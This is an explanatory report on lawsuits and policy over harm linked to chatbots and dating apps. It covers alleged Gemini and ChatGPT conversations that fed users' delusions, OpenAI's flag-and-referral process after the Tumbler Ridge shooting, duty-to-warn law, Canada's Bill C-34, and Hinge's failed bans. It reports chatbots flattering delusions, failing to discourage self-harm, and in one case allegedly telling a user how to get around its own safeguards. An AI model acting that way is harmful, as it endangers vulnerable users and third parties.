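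Moore and colleagues varied conversation length directly, by adding earlier messages from the same real chat. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they allowed for the model copying bad replies already in the chat, 100 extra messages still raised delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similar behaviour by about 6. This is the best evidence of the three that length itself matters, and it means a company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations will overestimate its safety. The models never had to continue from their own replies, though, so the experiment doesn't reproduce a spiral like the one the Gavalas family describes.

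### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Gavalas's alleged delusion put strangers at risk, but he was the one who died. In another case, police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the estate's claim that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was surveilling him and that he could trust nobody but the chatbot.

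Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lawyers, because Soelberg had posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through his chats. In them, ChatGPT tells him he isn't mentally ill and agrees that his mother and a friend tried to poison him. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking but didn't address the merits of the case. It said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and routes sensitive conversations to safer models.

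A warning or reminder on Soelberg's screen could not have reached Adams, who never used ChatGPT, didn't know what it was telling her son, and hadn't agreed to its terms of service. But her estate has to connect the chatbot to a killing that it never proposed in the public chats. ChatGPT supplied at most a motive, while Gemini, according to the Gavalas complaint, named the place and told the user to go there.

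Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, and he refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The state case has joined a group of suits against OpenAI that lawyers expected to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

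One plaintiff sued before anyone had died. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes her allegation that she warned OpenAI about her ex-boyfriend, naming him and describing the clinical-style reports about her that he was producing with ChatGPT and sending to her family and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked for the time being and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The Tumbler Ridge shooting raises more sharply the question of whether a company in that position should also call the police.

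### Did the chatbots cause it?

Complete transcripts would answer several of the disputed questions about Gavalas, including whether he or Gemini first brought up the romance, the agents and the storage centre, and what Gemini wrote each time he doubted the story. They couldn't establish what he would have done without Gemini. Extracts in a complaint are less informative than complete transcripts because a lawyer selects them.

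Prior illness is the obvious alternative explanation. Edelson says Gavalas had no history of mental illness, but a first psychotic episode can come without an earlier diagnosis, and his life was under strain. In January 2025 his wife said she wanted a divorce. He faced a domestic violence charge over an altercation that allegedly took place that night, and the couple had stopped paying their mortgage. Soelberg's difficulties went back further. His estate's complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and alcohol abuse, and his mother's estate describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o.

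Illness could explain why a man believed such a story, but it is a much weaker explanation for why he drove to a particular storage centre on a particular day. If the transcripts support the complaint, Gemini gave him the destination and the reason to go, and it's hard to see how he would have made the trip otherwise. The suicide is harder to attribute to a chatbot, because despair has many causes and people in his situation sometimes kill themselves without using one. The Adams killing is harder still, since Soelberg lived with his mother and could have become suspicious of her on his own.

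It also matters legally whether the company could have foreseen the harm, which depends partly on how many such users there are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Google's statement includes no comparable figure for Gemini.

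These numbers aren't evidence that chatbots make people ill, because any service of that size will have many users with psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 1 in 300 people. A chatbot company can therefore expect such users every week, which makes it difficult to argue that a delusional user is highly unusual. An armed trip to an airport is far rarer, and nobody has published a figure for it.

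### Safeguards for long role-plays

Google changed Gemini five weeks after the suit and said the changes were unrelated to it. The Miami Herald's *Gemini AI bot in South Florida suicide will be ‘updated,’ Google says* (2026) describes a one-touch link to a crisis hotline that stays on screen for the rest of the chat, an improvement on Meta's notice, which scrolled away. Google has also trained the model to avoid "confirming false beliefs" and to separate subjective experience from fact. Edelson called the response self-serving. The training matters more than the link, because Google says Gavalas had already received the hotline's number many times.

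A stronger measure, which would also have suited Billie's chats, is to make the model stop the role-play when the user seems to believe it. But in the story the complaint describes, hostile forces were holding the chatbot captive, so Gavalas could have taken a sudden refusal as proof that they had silenced it. The model would have needed to explain, as many times as he asked, that the earlier messages were fiction and that no robot existed.

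*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests a gentler way of doing this. It describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its ordinary assistant character. In one test conversation, Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model, drifted from that character as the user pressed it about AI consciousness, and it encouraged the user's theories despite the concern of the user's family. When the researchers limited the drift, it hedged instead. This is a single example, and limiting drift could hinder a novelist who needs the model to leave its ordinary character to write a convincing villain.

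Companies could limit that downside by stepping in only when a whole conversation shows a worrying pattern. Any one message from a spy romance looks harmless, but dozens of flags in five weeks are worrying, especially alongside photos of weapons. *AI Psychosis* includes a simple version, in which software scores each new user message for delusion-related language and passes the score to the model. If 0.07% of users are at risk, the detector from the earlier worked example gives about 16 false alarms for each true one, compared with 1,100 for dangerous meetings. Among 800 million users, that is still about 8 million false alarms a week, so the response would have to be mild and automatic, such as a more sceptical tone.

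The narrowest proposal is that a model should refuse to send users on real errands as part of a fictional story. It could write a heist at a Miami warehouse, but it would not give a real address, tell the user to go there now, or stay in character when he reports that he has arrived. The model would not have to judge whether a user is delusional. The rule would inconvenience people who play games that take place in real streets, though an app built for such games could use locations its designers had checked. It would probably have prevented both of Gavalas's trips, but not what allegedly happened at his home on 2 October, which would have required one of the broader safeguards.

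Broader restrictions would take something away from people who enjoy a companion and know what it is. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to reduce sycophancy, some users complained that ChatGPT had lost its personality, and Altman promised to bring some of it back. Moore and colleagues' results suggest why it is hard to reduce sycophancy without losing personality. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the rate of delusion-linked replies fell from 50.3% to 15.6%, and the rate of romantic and similar replies fell from 36.0% to 11.1%. Those users would lose very little if companions refused to send people on real errands, such as a trip to a warehouse, because the companions could still be affectionate.

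## ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: flagged, banned, not reported to police

About eight months before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, people at OpenAI read what she had been writing to ChatGPT. The company closed her account but didn't tell the police. In Jonathan Gavalas's case, it isn't clear whether anyone at Google ever read his most alarming conversations. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge has been partly about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, but mostly about whom OpenAI should have told.

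### What OpenAI admits

Most of what OpenAI admits is in a letter that its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, sixteen days after the attack. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the rules but didn't refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referring a user to the police.

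Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She was 18. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who come back, but the company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told police about the first account.

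O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today, because it had since made its criteria more flexible. She dated the work with outside experts on those criteria to "several months ago". If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI had a standard under which it would have called the police while they could still have acted, but it apparently didn't recheck the accounts it had closed under the old criteria. Rechecking them would have been much less work than monitoring every user, since reviewers had already flagged them.

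### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes how the company monitors conversations. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and considers any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach that leads to a ban, or send the case for closer investigation. Staff then investigate by assessing the overall risk against structured criteria, consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

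Reviewers seem originally to have looked for a target, a means and a time. O'Leary explained the change by saying that a user may mention none of these to ChatGPT and still be about to attack someone. The word "imminent" remains in the April description, but OpenAI can't mean it in the ordinary sense, because it says it would now refer the account of someone who attacked eight months later. In practice the test probably depends on how worrying the whole pattern looks. That is more sensible than a checklist but harder for outsiders to verify, and OpenAI's public description leaves out the structured criteria.

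The company's transparency page also doesn't show how often it calls the police about violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data, but those come from governments. US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but no general law requires them to report threats, which may be why there is no count of police referrals. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria produce dozens of referrals a year or tens of thousands, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

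### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

Thirty new plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Altman around the start of September 2026, bringing the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the company's walking out of mediation inexcusable and said the province meant to join the litigation. The province did so on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

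The plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that two employees who reviewed the account in June 2025 thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If this is true, someone else at OpenAI must have overruled them or did not act on the recommendation. O'Leary gave only the company's conclusion and mentioned no disagreement. Internal messages from that month would presumably show whether the allegation is true.

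Those messages could be very damaging to OpenAI, which could hardly call the harm unforeseeable if its own staff had predicted it in writing. But reviews have several stages partly so that some recommendations can be overruled. A jury would want to know why OpenAI rejected this one, and how many similar warnings its reviewers raised about people who never hurt anyone.

The suits also concern what ChatGPT wrote. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in the autumn that the chatbot had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its own safeguards. The articles relied at least partly on unnamed sources. The public may soon be able to check them. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California who is hearing the cases, ordered the release of the chat logs on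 8 December, apart from passages about weapons and explosives. According to the Canadian Press, she said a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts providers from disclosing their users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This might worry users, since it leaves open whether their chats have the same legal protection as their emails. The finding matters less to OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police, because the Act lets a provider volunteer information to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Even if the Act did apply, OpenAI could have called the police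 about a case it considered urgent. The plaintiffs have to show that it was obliged to make that call.

### The duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases that obligation on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a California precedent about psychotherapists. The case is the origin of the American duty to warn, a legal obligation to alert a person in danger, or the police, to a threat made by someone else.

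In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior told the staff to take no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

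American law generally doesn't require people to control what others do or to warn those at risk. The California Supreme Court relied on an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist has one with a patient. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

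The court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. He killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because the threat identified no particular victim. A later California statute likewise makes therapists liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

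That limit is a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Their case resembles *Thompson* if Van Rootselaar wrote about shootings in general. OpenAI would have a harder time defending itself if the logs show her writing about her own school, since a small town's secondary school is a definite group of people the police could have protected. The woman who says she warned OpenAI about her ex-boyfriend fits the precedent much better, because she identified herself as the person in danger.

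Stacey argues that a special relationship existed because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but the judges in 1976 had to extend the law to cover therapists too, and their reasons are more useful here than the job title. A therapist learns things that nobody else knows, has training to judge them, and sees the patient again. OpenAI's reviewers had that kind of private knowledge and some of the training, but they had never met the user, couldn't ask her anything, and were dealing with one account among hundreds of millions.

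The plaintiffs might do better to drop the comparison to therapy and rely on OpenAI's review process. OpenAI chose to look for dangerous users and trained people to decide which ones to report to the police. American courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly carrying out a protective task they took on voluntarily. But the courts usually require that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the protection, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI's reviewers.

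The precedent might not govern these cases anyway. OpenAI earlier argued that they should be heard in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

### OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case

OpenAI has made the opposing argument most simply in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that the widow of one victim sued the company in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. A survivor has since also sued. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable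 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

The first half of that defence is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban. But reading someone's violent messages is very different from knowing about a plan, and OpenAI says it did not see an imminent plan.

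If liability depended on what a company actually knew, a company could avoid it by employing no reviewers. *Tarasoff* avoided this problem by also covering what the therapist should have known. Applied to chatbots, though, "should have known" comes close to a legal requirement to monitor everyone's conversations, and chat reviewing is not an established profession with standards a court could use to decide how much monitoring is enough. As a compromise, a court could hold companies only to the standards of the review they choose to run, though that would still give them some reason to run less of it.

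In both cases OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. In the Tumbler Ridge suits it argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games. The judge in *Garcia* left that question open early in the case, but Futurism quotes her view that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The First Amendment argument also does little against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim is about how its employees handled a warning, not what ChatGPT wrote.

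In the latest reported step in her case, the widow has answered that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In California, OpenAI's request to dismiss all 41 suits also appears to be undecided, so no court is yet known to have ruled on whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn.

### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, without waiting for the courts, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would regulate large chatbot services as well as social media and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. The bill's ban on companion-like deceptions, such as posing as human, would have mattered most in Bue's case. Another part seems to be a response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

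Section 51 of Bill C-34, reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, applies when a user expresses a suicidal thought or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and where the user can reach a human being. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to the shooting.

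The bill doesn't require companies to call the police. Law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that operators would have to describe any protocol for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. A company with no protocol could apparently comply by saying so. The Commission could also publish guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Section 52 goes further by requiring operators to take whatever measures later regulations prescribe for users who express such intentions, and its wording looks broad enough to include a duty to report.

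Penalties for breaking the rules would be up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences.

Section 51 might have helped Van Rootselaar if she did tell ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The section covers suicidal thoughts as well as threats, so it could have put her in touch with a person before anyone had to decide whether she was dangerous to others. She might not have talked to that person, though. Someone who has decided to kill people can end the chat, and someone who writes about killing as fiction hasn't expressed an intention to do it.

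The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so its minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed. Public debate has focused more on the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 than on its chatbot duties. Even after Parliament passes the bill, most of it can't work until the government writes regulations, including the one that sets how many users a chatbot needs before the law covers it.

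### How well violent words predict violence

Any referral threshold assumes that reviewers can tell from text who is likely to attack. Research on past attackers gives this some support. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. Before about four in five of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it, but only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets. An FBI study of 63 active shooters between 2000 and 2013 found that 56% had revealed an intention to commit violence to a third party, which threat assessors call leakage. A message to ChatGPT is more like leakage than a threat because the target never sees it, so chat logs may well contain the more useful kind of warning.

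These studies started with attackers and looked backwards, so they measure something like recall. They don't show what share of the people who write such things go on to attack, but it must be very small because attacks are so rare. Threatening language alone isn't a reliable sign of who is most dangerous either. In a 1991 study of disturbing letters to members of the US Congress, Park Dietz and colleagues found that writers who made threats were less likely than the others to try to approach the politician in person.

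Schools judge whether a threat is serious by talking to the pupil. Dewey Cornell and colleagues had school teams in Virginia assess 188 threats using a set of guidelines, and the teams classed about 70% as passing remarks that an explanation or apology could settle. Staff could ask a pupil what he had meant, ask his friends and parents whether anything was wrong, and find out whether he had access to a gun. OpenAI's reviewers can't do any of this. They can read a great deal of what a user wrote, perhaps months of it, but they have to guess whether she meant it.

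The best argument for a referral is that it passes the case to someone who can find out more, so a reviewer can make one without being sure that an attack is coming. For the same reason, the police may not always be the right people to receive it. A school or a local mental health team could do much of the checking, if a company in San Francisco knew which one to call. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police and better referrals of users to local helplines, but that leaves out schools and local mental health teams.

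### Reading the chats, and who comes to the door

Referring a user to police can itself turn a conversation into a dangerous physical encounter. In 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. No chatbot was involved, and most such checks end peacefully. But if a company sends police to thousands of homes, some visits will go badly, and because violence is rare, most of the people visited will have been no danger to anyone.

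Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, expects Bill C-34 to make this worse. In an Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules, he argues that a service can't find every conversation the bill covers without scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. He also argues that vague duties backed by large fines will push companies to report wrongly flagged conversations to the police, and suggests that the police could count as a crisis service under section 51.

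That last reading seems strained, since section 51 directs the user to a service and doesn't require the company to send the conversation anywhere. The fines would mostly punish a company whose chatbot fails to interrupt, so a company worried about them would interrupt users too often, which is annoying but doesn't send police to their homes. The pressure to over-report comes more from the lawsuits. A company that calls the police about a harmless user will rarely face 41 suits for it, so a lawyer advising OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge would tell it to call more often. Section 52 could add to that pressure, depending on the regulations.

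The privacy objection is stronger. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate* that a chat with a bot is more like a private message than a social media post, because it has no audience. Canada's previous online harms bill exempted private messages and didn't generally require companies to search for harmful content. Geist sees little difference between reading someone's chatbot prompts and reading their emails or searches, and would prefer a law that made companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Bill C-34 requires that disclosure, but it also adds section 51, which a company can't obey without some automatic monitoring. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

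The comparison with email is good but not exact, because a chatbot has to process every message to reply to it. The same model could detect a threat to kill someone, stop, and offer a crisis line without any employee needing to see the exchange. The greater loss of privacy comes when a person reads the conversation and decides whether to pass it on. Legislators could therefore require the interruption but reserve human review and referral for a much smaller number of cases.

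People may also stop confiding in chatbots. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* raised a similar worry about therapy, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more violence would follow. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. Such a comparison can miss other differences between states, and Edwards couldn't observe what patients kept to themselves. His finding is still a reason for caution, especially given how many people write to ChatGPT about suicide every week. If they come to think that a dark message may bring the police, some of them will say less, and the chatbot will have fewer chances to direct them to help.

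How much they would lose depends on how often companies refer people who were never dangerous, and nobody has published that figure. Bill C-34 would reveal how many times a company notified the police, but apparently not what the police found. Without that, a regulator couldn't tell what share of referrals involved someone dangerous or whether a threshold was too low. Police forces could provide this information by recording the outcome of each referral and reporting the totals to the Commission.

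## Hinge and Tinder: matching women with a man already reported for rape

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge from a user's messages whether she would hurt anyone. Hinge, a dating app, had much better evidence about Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist. A woman who met him through the app reported to the company the day after their first date that he had raped her. Hinge replied that it was acting on her report, but its software kept introducing him to women for more than two years.

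Hinge belongs to Match Group, which also owns Tinder, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up*, the result of an 18-month investigation by journalists in the Dating Apps Reporting Project, estimates that Match Group controls about half of the world's online dating market.

### Two reports and two bans

The woman, who was 33, met Matthews in a Denver park on 28 September 2020 and walked with him to his apartment, where he made her a drink. She woke up hours later, naked on his floor, and went to a hospital for a rape examination. Four months after she reported him, Hinge recommended him to her again. On 30 January 2021 she sent the company a link to his profile and warned that he was "a potential threat to other women within the Hinge community". Half an hour later an employee replied that Hinge had permanently banned Matthews in September, and that he seemed to have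 opened a new account with completely different login details. The employee said Hinge had now banned that account too, and had "taken additional steps to ensure that he permanently stays off Hinge".

These emails appear in the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), which six women filed in a Denver court on 16 December 2025. The women allege that Matthews drugged and sexually assaulted them, and they are suing him, Hinge, Tinder, Match Group and its former parent company, IAC.

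Matthews kept using his real name, photographs and job. In autumn 2022, a former medical school classmate saw Hinge promoting him as a "Standout", one of the profiles its algorithm predicts a member will like most. Around Christmas, women in a Denver Facebook group posted about 150 comments about him, and several described accepting a drink, blacking out and waking to an assault. According to The Markup, two more women reported him to the company within about two weeks in January and early February 2023. One of them also went to the police, who arrested him on 27 March. A jury convicted him in August 2024 of 35 counts involving 11 women, and that October a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life in prison.

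Two of the six plaintiffs in the civil suit allege assaults in January 2020 and on 19 September 2020, before Hinge had received the first known report, so the company could not have protected them by acting on that report. The complaint nevertheless calls Matthews a "known rapist" in its account of the second alleged assault. The other four plaintiffs allege assaults between spring 2021 and January 2023, after Hinge had twice promised that he was gone.

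Colorado Public Radio's *Hinge and Tinder ignored Denver women’s complaints about serial rapist, lawsuit alleges* (2025) includes the allegation that the company didn't report Matthews to the police either. That omission is easier to defend than the failed bans. An adult who tells a dating app about a rape may not want a police investigation, and a company that calls the police without asking her takes that decision away from her. But to keep Matthews off its app, Hinge only had to recognise him when he came back, which didn't require involving the police or predicting what he would do next.

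### How Hinge chooses whom to show

A Hinge profile has six photographs and three short written answers. Members "like" something on a profile to show interest, and the app infers their tastes from the profiles they like or reject. Members can pay for greater visibility, and people who see their profiles can't tell they paid. Tinder also uses members' earlier choices but puts more weight on distance.

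Hinge introduced its "Most Compatible" feature in July 2018. Each day it pairs a member with one other person and recommends them to each other. According to the complaint, it uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the textbook version, people in two groups each rank everyone in the other group. Everyone in the first group proposes to their favourite. Anyone who receives several proposals provisionally keeps the best and rejects the others. Those who are rejected propose to their next choice, until nobody has a proposal left to make. At the end, no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Hinge doesn't have complete rankings, so it has to predict them from members' behaviour.

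The method predicts only who is likely to want whom and does not measure danger, so a doctor with a dog and hiking photographs ranks well. At Hinge, a safety report seems to have affected matching only through a ban, which removes an account from the pool before the software ranks anyone. Once Matthews had a new account that nobody had linked to the old one, the algorithm ranked him like any other attractive newcomer.

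Hinge could also have used reports when ranking profiles, for instance by keeping a man out of Standouts while staff investigated a complaint against him. This would suit cases where the evidence is too weak for a ban. Uber, the next case, scores the risk of a pairing before making it.

Like the Matthews case, a report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee suggests that ranking by appeal can favour the wrong people. According to Greig (2026), in *Congressional probe faults Match Group*, the committee found that Tinder tended to show people scammers and other abusive users more readily than ordinary members, and that Match Group knew this. Nearly 1.5 million such accounts matched with legitimate users on Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. Yoel Roth, a senior Match Group official, replied that the report "mischaracterizes" the company's investment in safety. The committee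 was studying fraud, and scammers design their profiles to attract people, so the finding doesn't show that Tinder also favours violent men.

A recommendation may also make people more willing to meet. The complaint cites Hinge's 2018 data for its claim that members were 800% more likely to seek a date with a Most Compatible match. Most of that increase presumably comes from the feature picking pairs who are likely to get on, but a dangerous man recommended this way is also more likely to get a meeting.

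### Sentinel, and the details it didn't use

Match Group has a central database, Sentinel, which since 2019 has recorded every user reported for rape or assault on any of its apps. Company insiders told the journalists that by 2022 Sentinel was recording hundreds of serious incidents a week. When one app bans a user for an offense such as sexual assault, staff create a case with the phone number and email address from the account. The other apps receive the case and are supposed to ban anyone who uses either the number or the address.

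Sentinel also stores the banned account's photographs, date of birth and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection). Internal documents show that Match Group did not use these to ban a user who appeared on another of its apps. Hinge's staff had listed as one of its weaknesses that it had "no way to find" the original profile of someone who had created several. OkCupid did have a tool that automatically banned profiles linked to a previously banned phone number, photograph or web address. Michael Lawrie, who ran OkCupid's safety team until 2022, said he had urged Match Group to give such tools to all its apps.

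The journalists tested the system by creating Tinder accounts and reporting them for sexual assault. Tinder banned the accounts, but the journalists could soon use the same name, birthday and photographs to open new ones and to join Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* reports that they repeated the test in December 2025. Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish still let banned users back in with the same details, and the replacement accounts from the earlier test were all still in good standing.

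A ban that matched name, birthday and photograph together would almost never remove the wrong man. Name and birthday alone would be less reliable. Hinge had about 23 million users in 2024. If half are men, 1 man in 200 is called Stephen, and their birthdays are spread over 10,000 dates, about six Stephens would share each date of birth, and a ban on one would wrongly remove the other five. But those five would not have Matthews's photographs, and software can find copies of known pictures with the same kind of hash-matching that OpenAI uses on uploaded files. Violence is hard to predict because it is rare, but that hardly matters when a company is only looking for somebody it has already banned.

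Hinge told the woman in 2021 that Matthews had returned using completely different login details, but the plaintiffs allege that he continued to link his personal phone number to his profiles. If the plaintiffs are right, Sentinel should have caught him even with the details it used. If Hinge was right, only details that Sentinel did not use could have identified him. Match Group's records should show which account is correct.

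The company knew that people evaded its bans. In November 2021 it sued a Florida man who had opened nearly 70 accounts on its apps and threatened other users. In that suit it acknowledged that a banned person could sometimes return by changing certain information. The plaintiffs argue that it could have sought a similar court order against Matthews, but a working photograph check would have been faster and cheaper.

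Match Group didn't comment on the women's suit before The Markup published its story. In its February 2025 statement on the original investigation, the company said it takes all such reports seriously and that its staff "vigilantly remove and block accounts" that break its rules. It didn't dispute that it had kept records of harm for years without publishing them.

MacLellan (2025) reports in *Match Group's rape problem* that a shareholder sued the company's board that August, quoting the findings on Sentinel at length. According to Law360's *Match Group Hit With Del. Suit Over Dating App Safety*, another shareholder has sued in Delaware for board records to find out whether the directors properly monitored reports of sexual assault.

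### Is meeting through an app more dangerous?

The most detailed American study comes from Utah. Valentine, Miles and colleagues (2022), in *Dating App Facilitated Sexual Assault*, reviewed the charts of 3,413 people who had a forensic examination after a sexual assault between 2017 and 2020. They counted a case as a dating-app assault if the victim was at least 14, had met the attacker through an app or dating site, and suffered the assault at their first meeting in person. There were 274 such cases, 8% of the total and 14% of the 1,968 assaults by acquaintances. The researchers compared them with the other 1,694 acquaintance cases:

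| | Dating-app assaults | Other acquaintance assaults |
|---|---|---|
| Male victims | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Victim reported mental illness or took psychiatric medication | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| Victim drank alcohol beforehand | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Victim lost consciousness | 34.9% | 50.1% |

The dating-app assaults were also more violent. The attacker strangled the victim in 32.4% of them, and more victims had injuries. Matthews drugged women, which was not typical, since most victims of dating-app assaults in Utah stayed conscious.

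Valentine and colleagues propose that sexual predators use dating apps as "hunting grounds for vulnerable victims". Their figures are consistent with that, but the extra violence might also occur at first meetings between near-strangers that were not arranged through an app. Every dating-app case was a first meeting with a near-stranger, while the other acquaintances include friends and colleagues whom the victim may have known for years. A fairer comparison would be with first dates arranged in other ways.

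The sample is also selective because it covers only victims who had an examination and agreed to speak to the police. The researchers cite a national study in which only 21% of victims received medical care after a rape. If people who meet an attacker on an app tend to seek help only after severe violence, perhaps because they expect others to blame them, the sample will make dating-app rapes look more violent than they are, though the bias could also run the other way.

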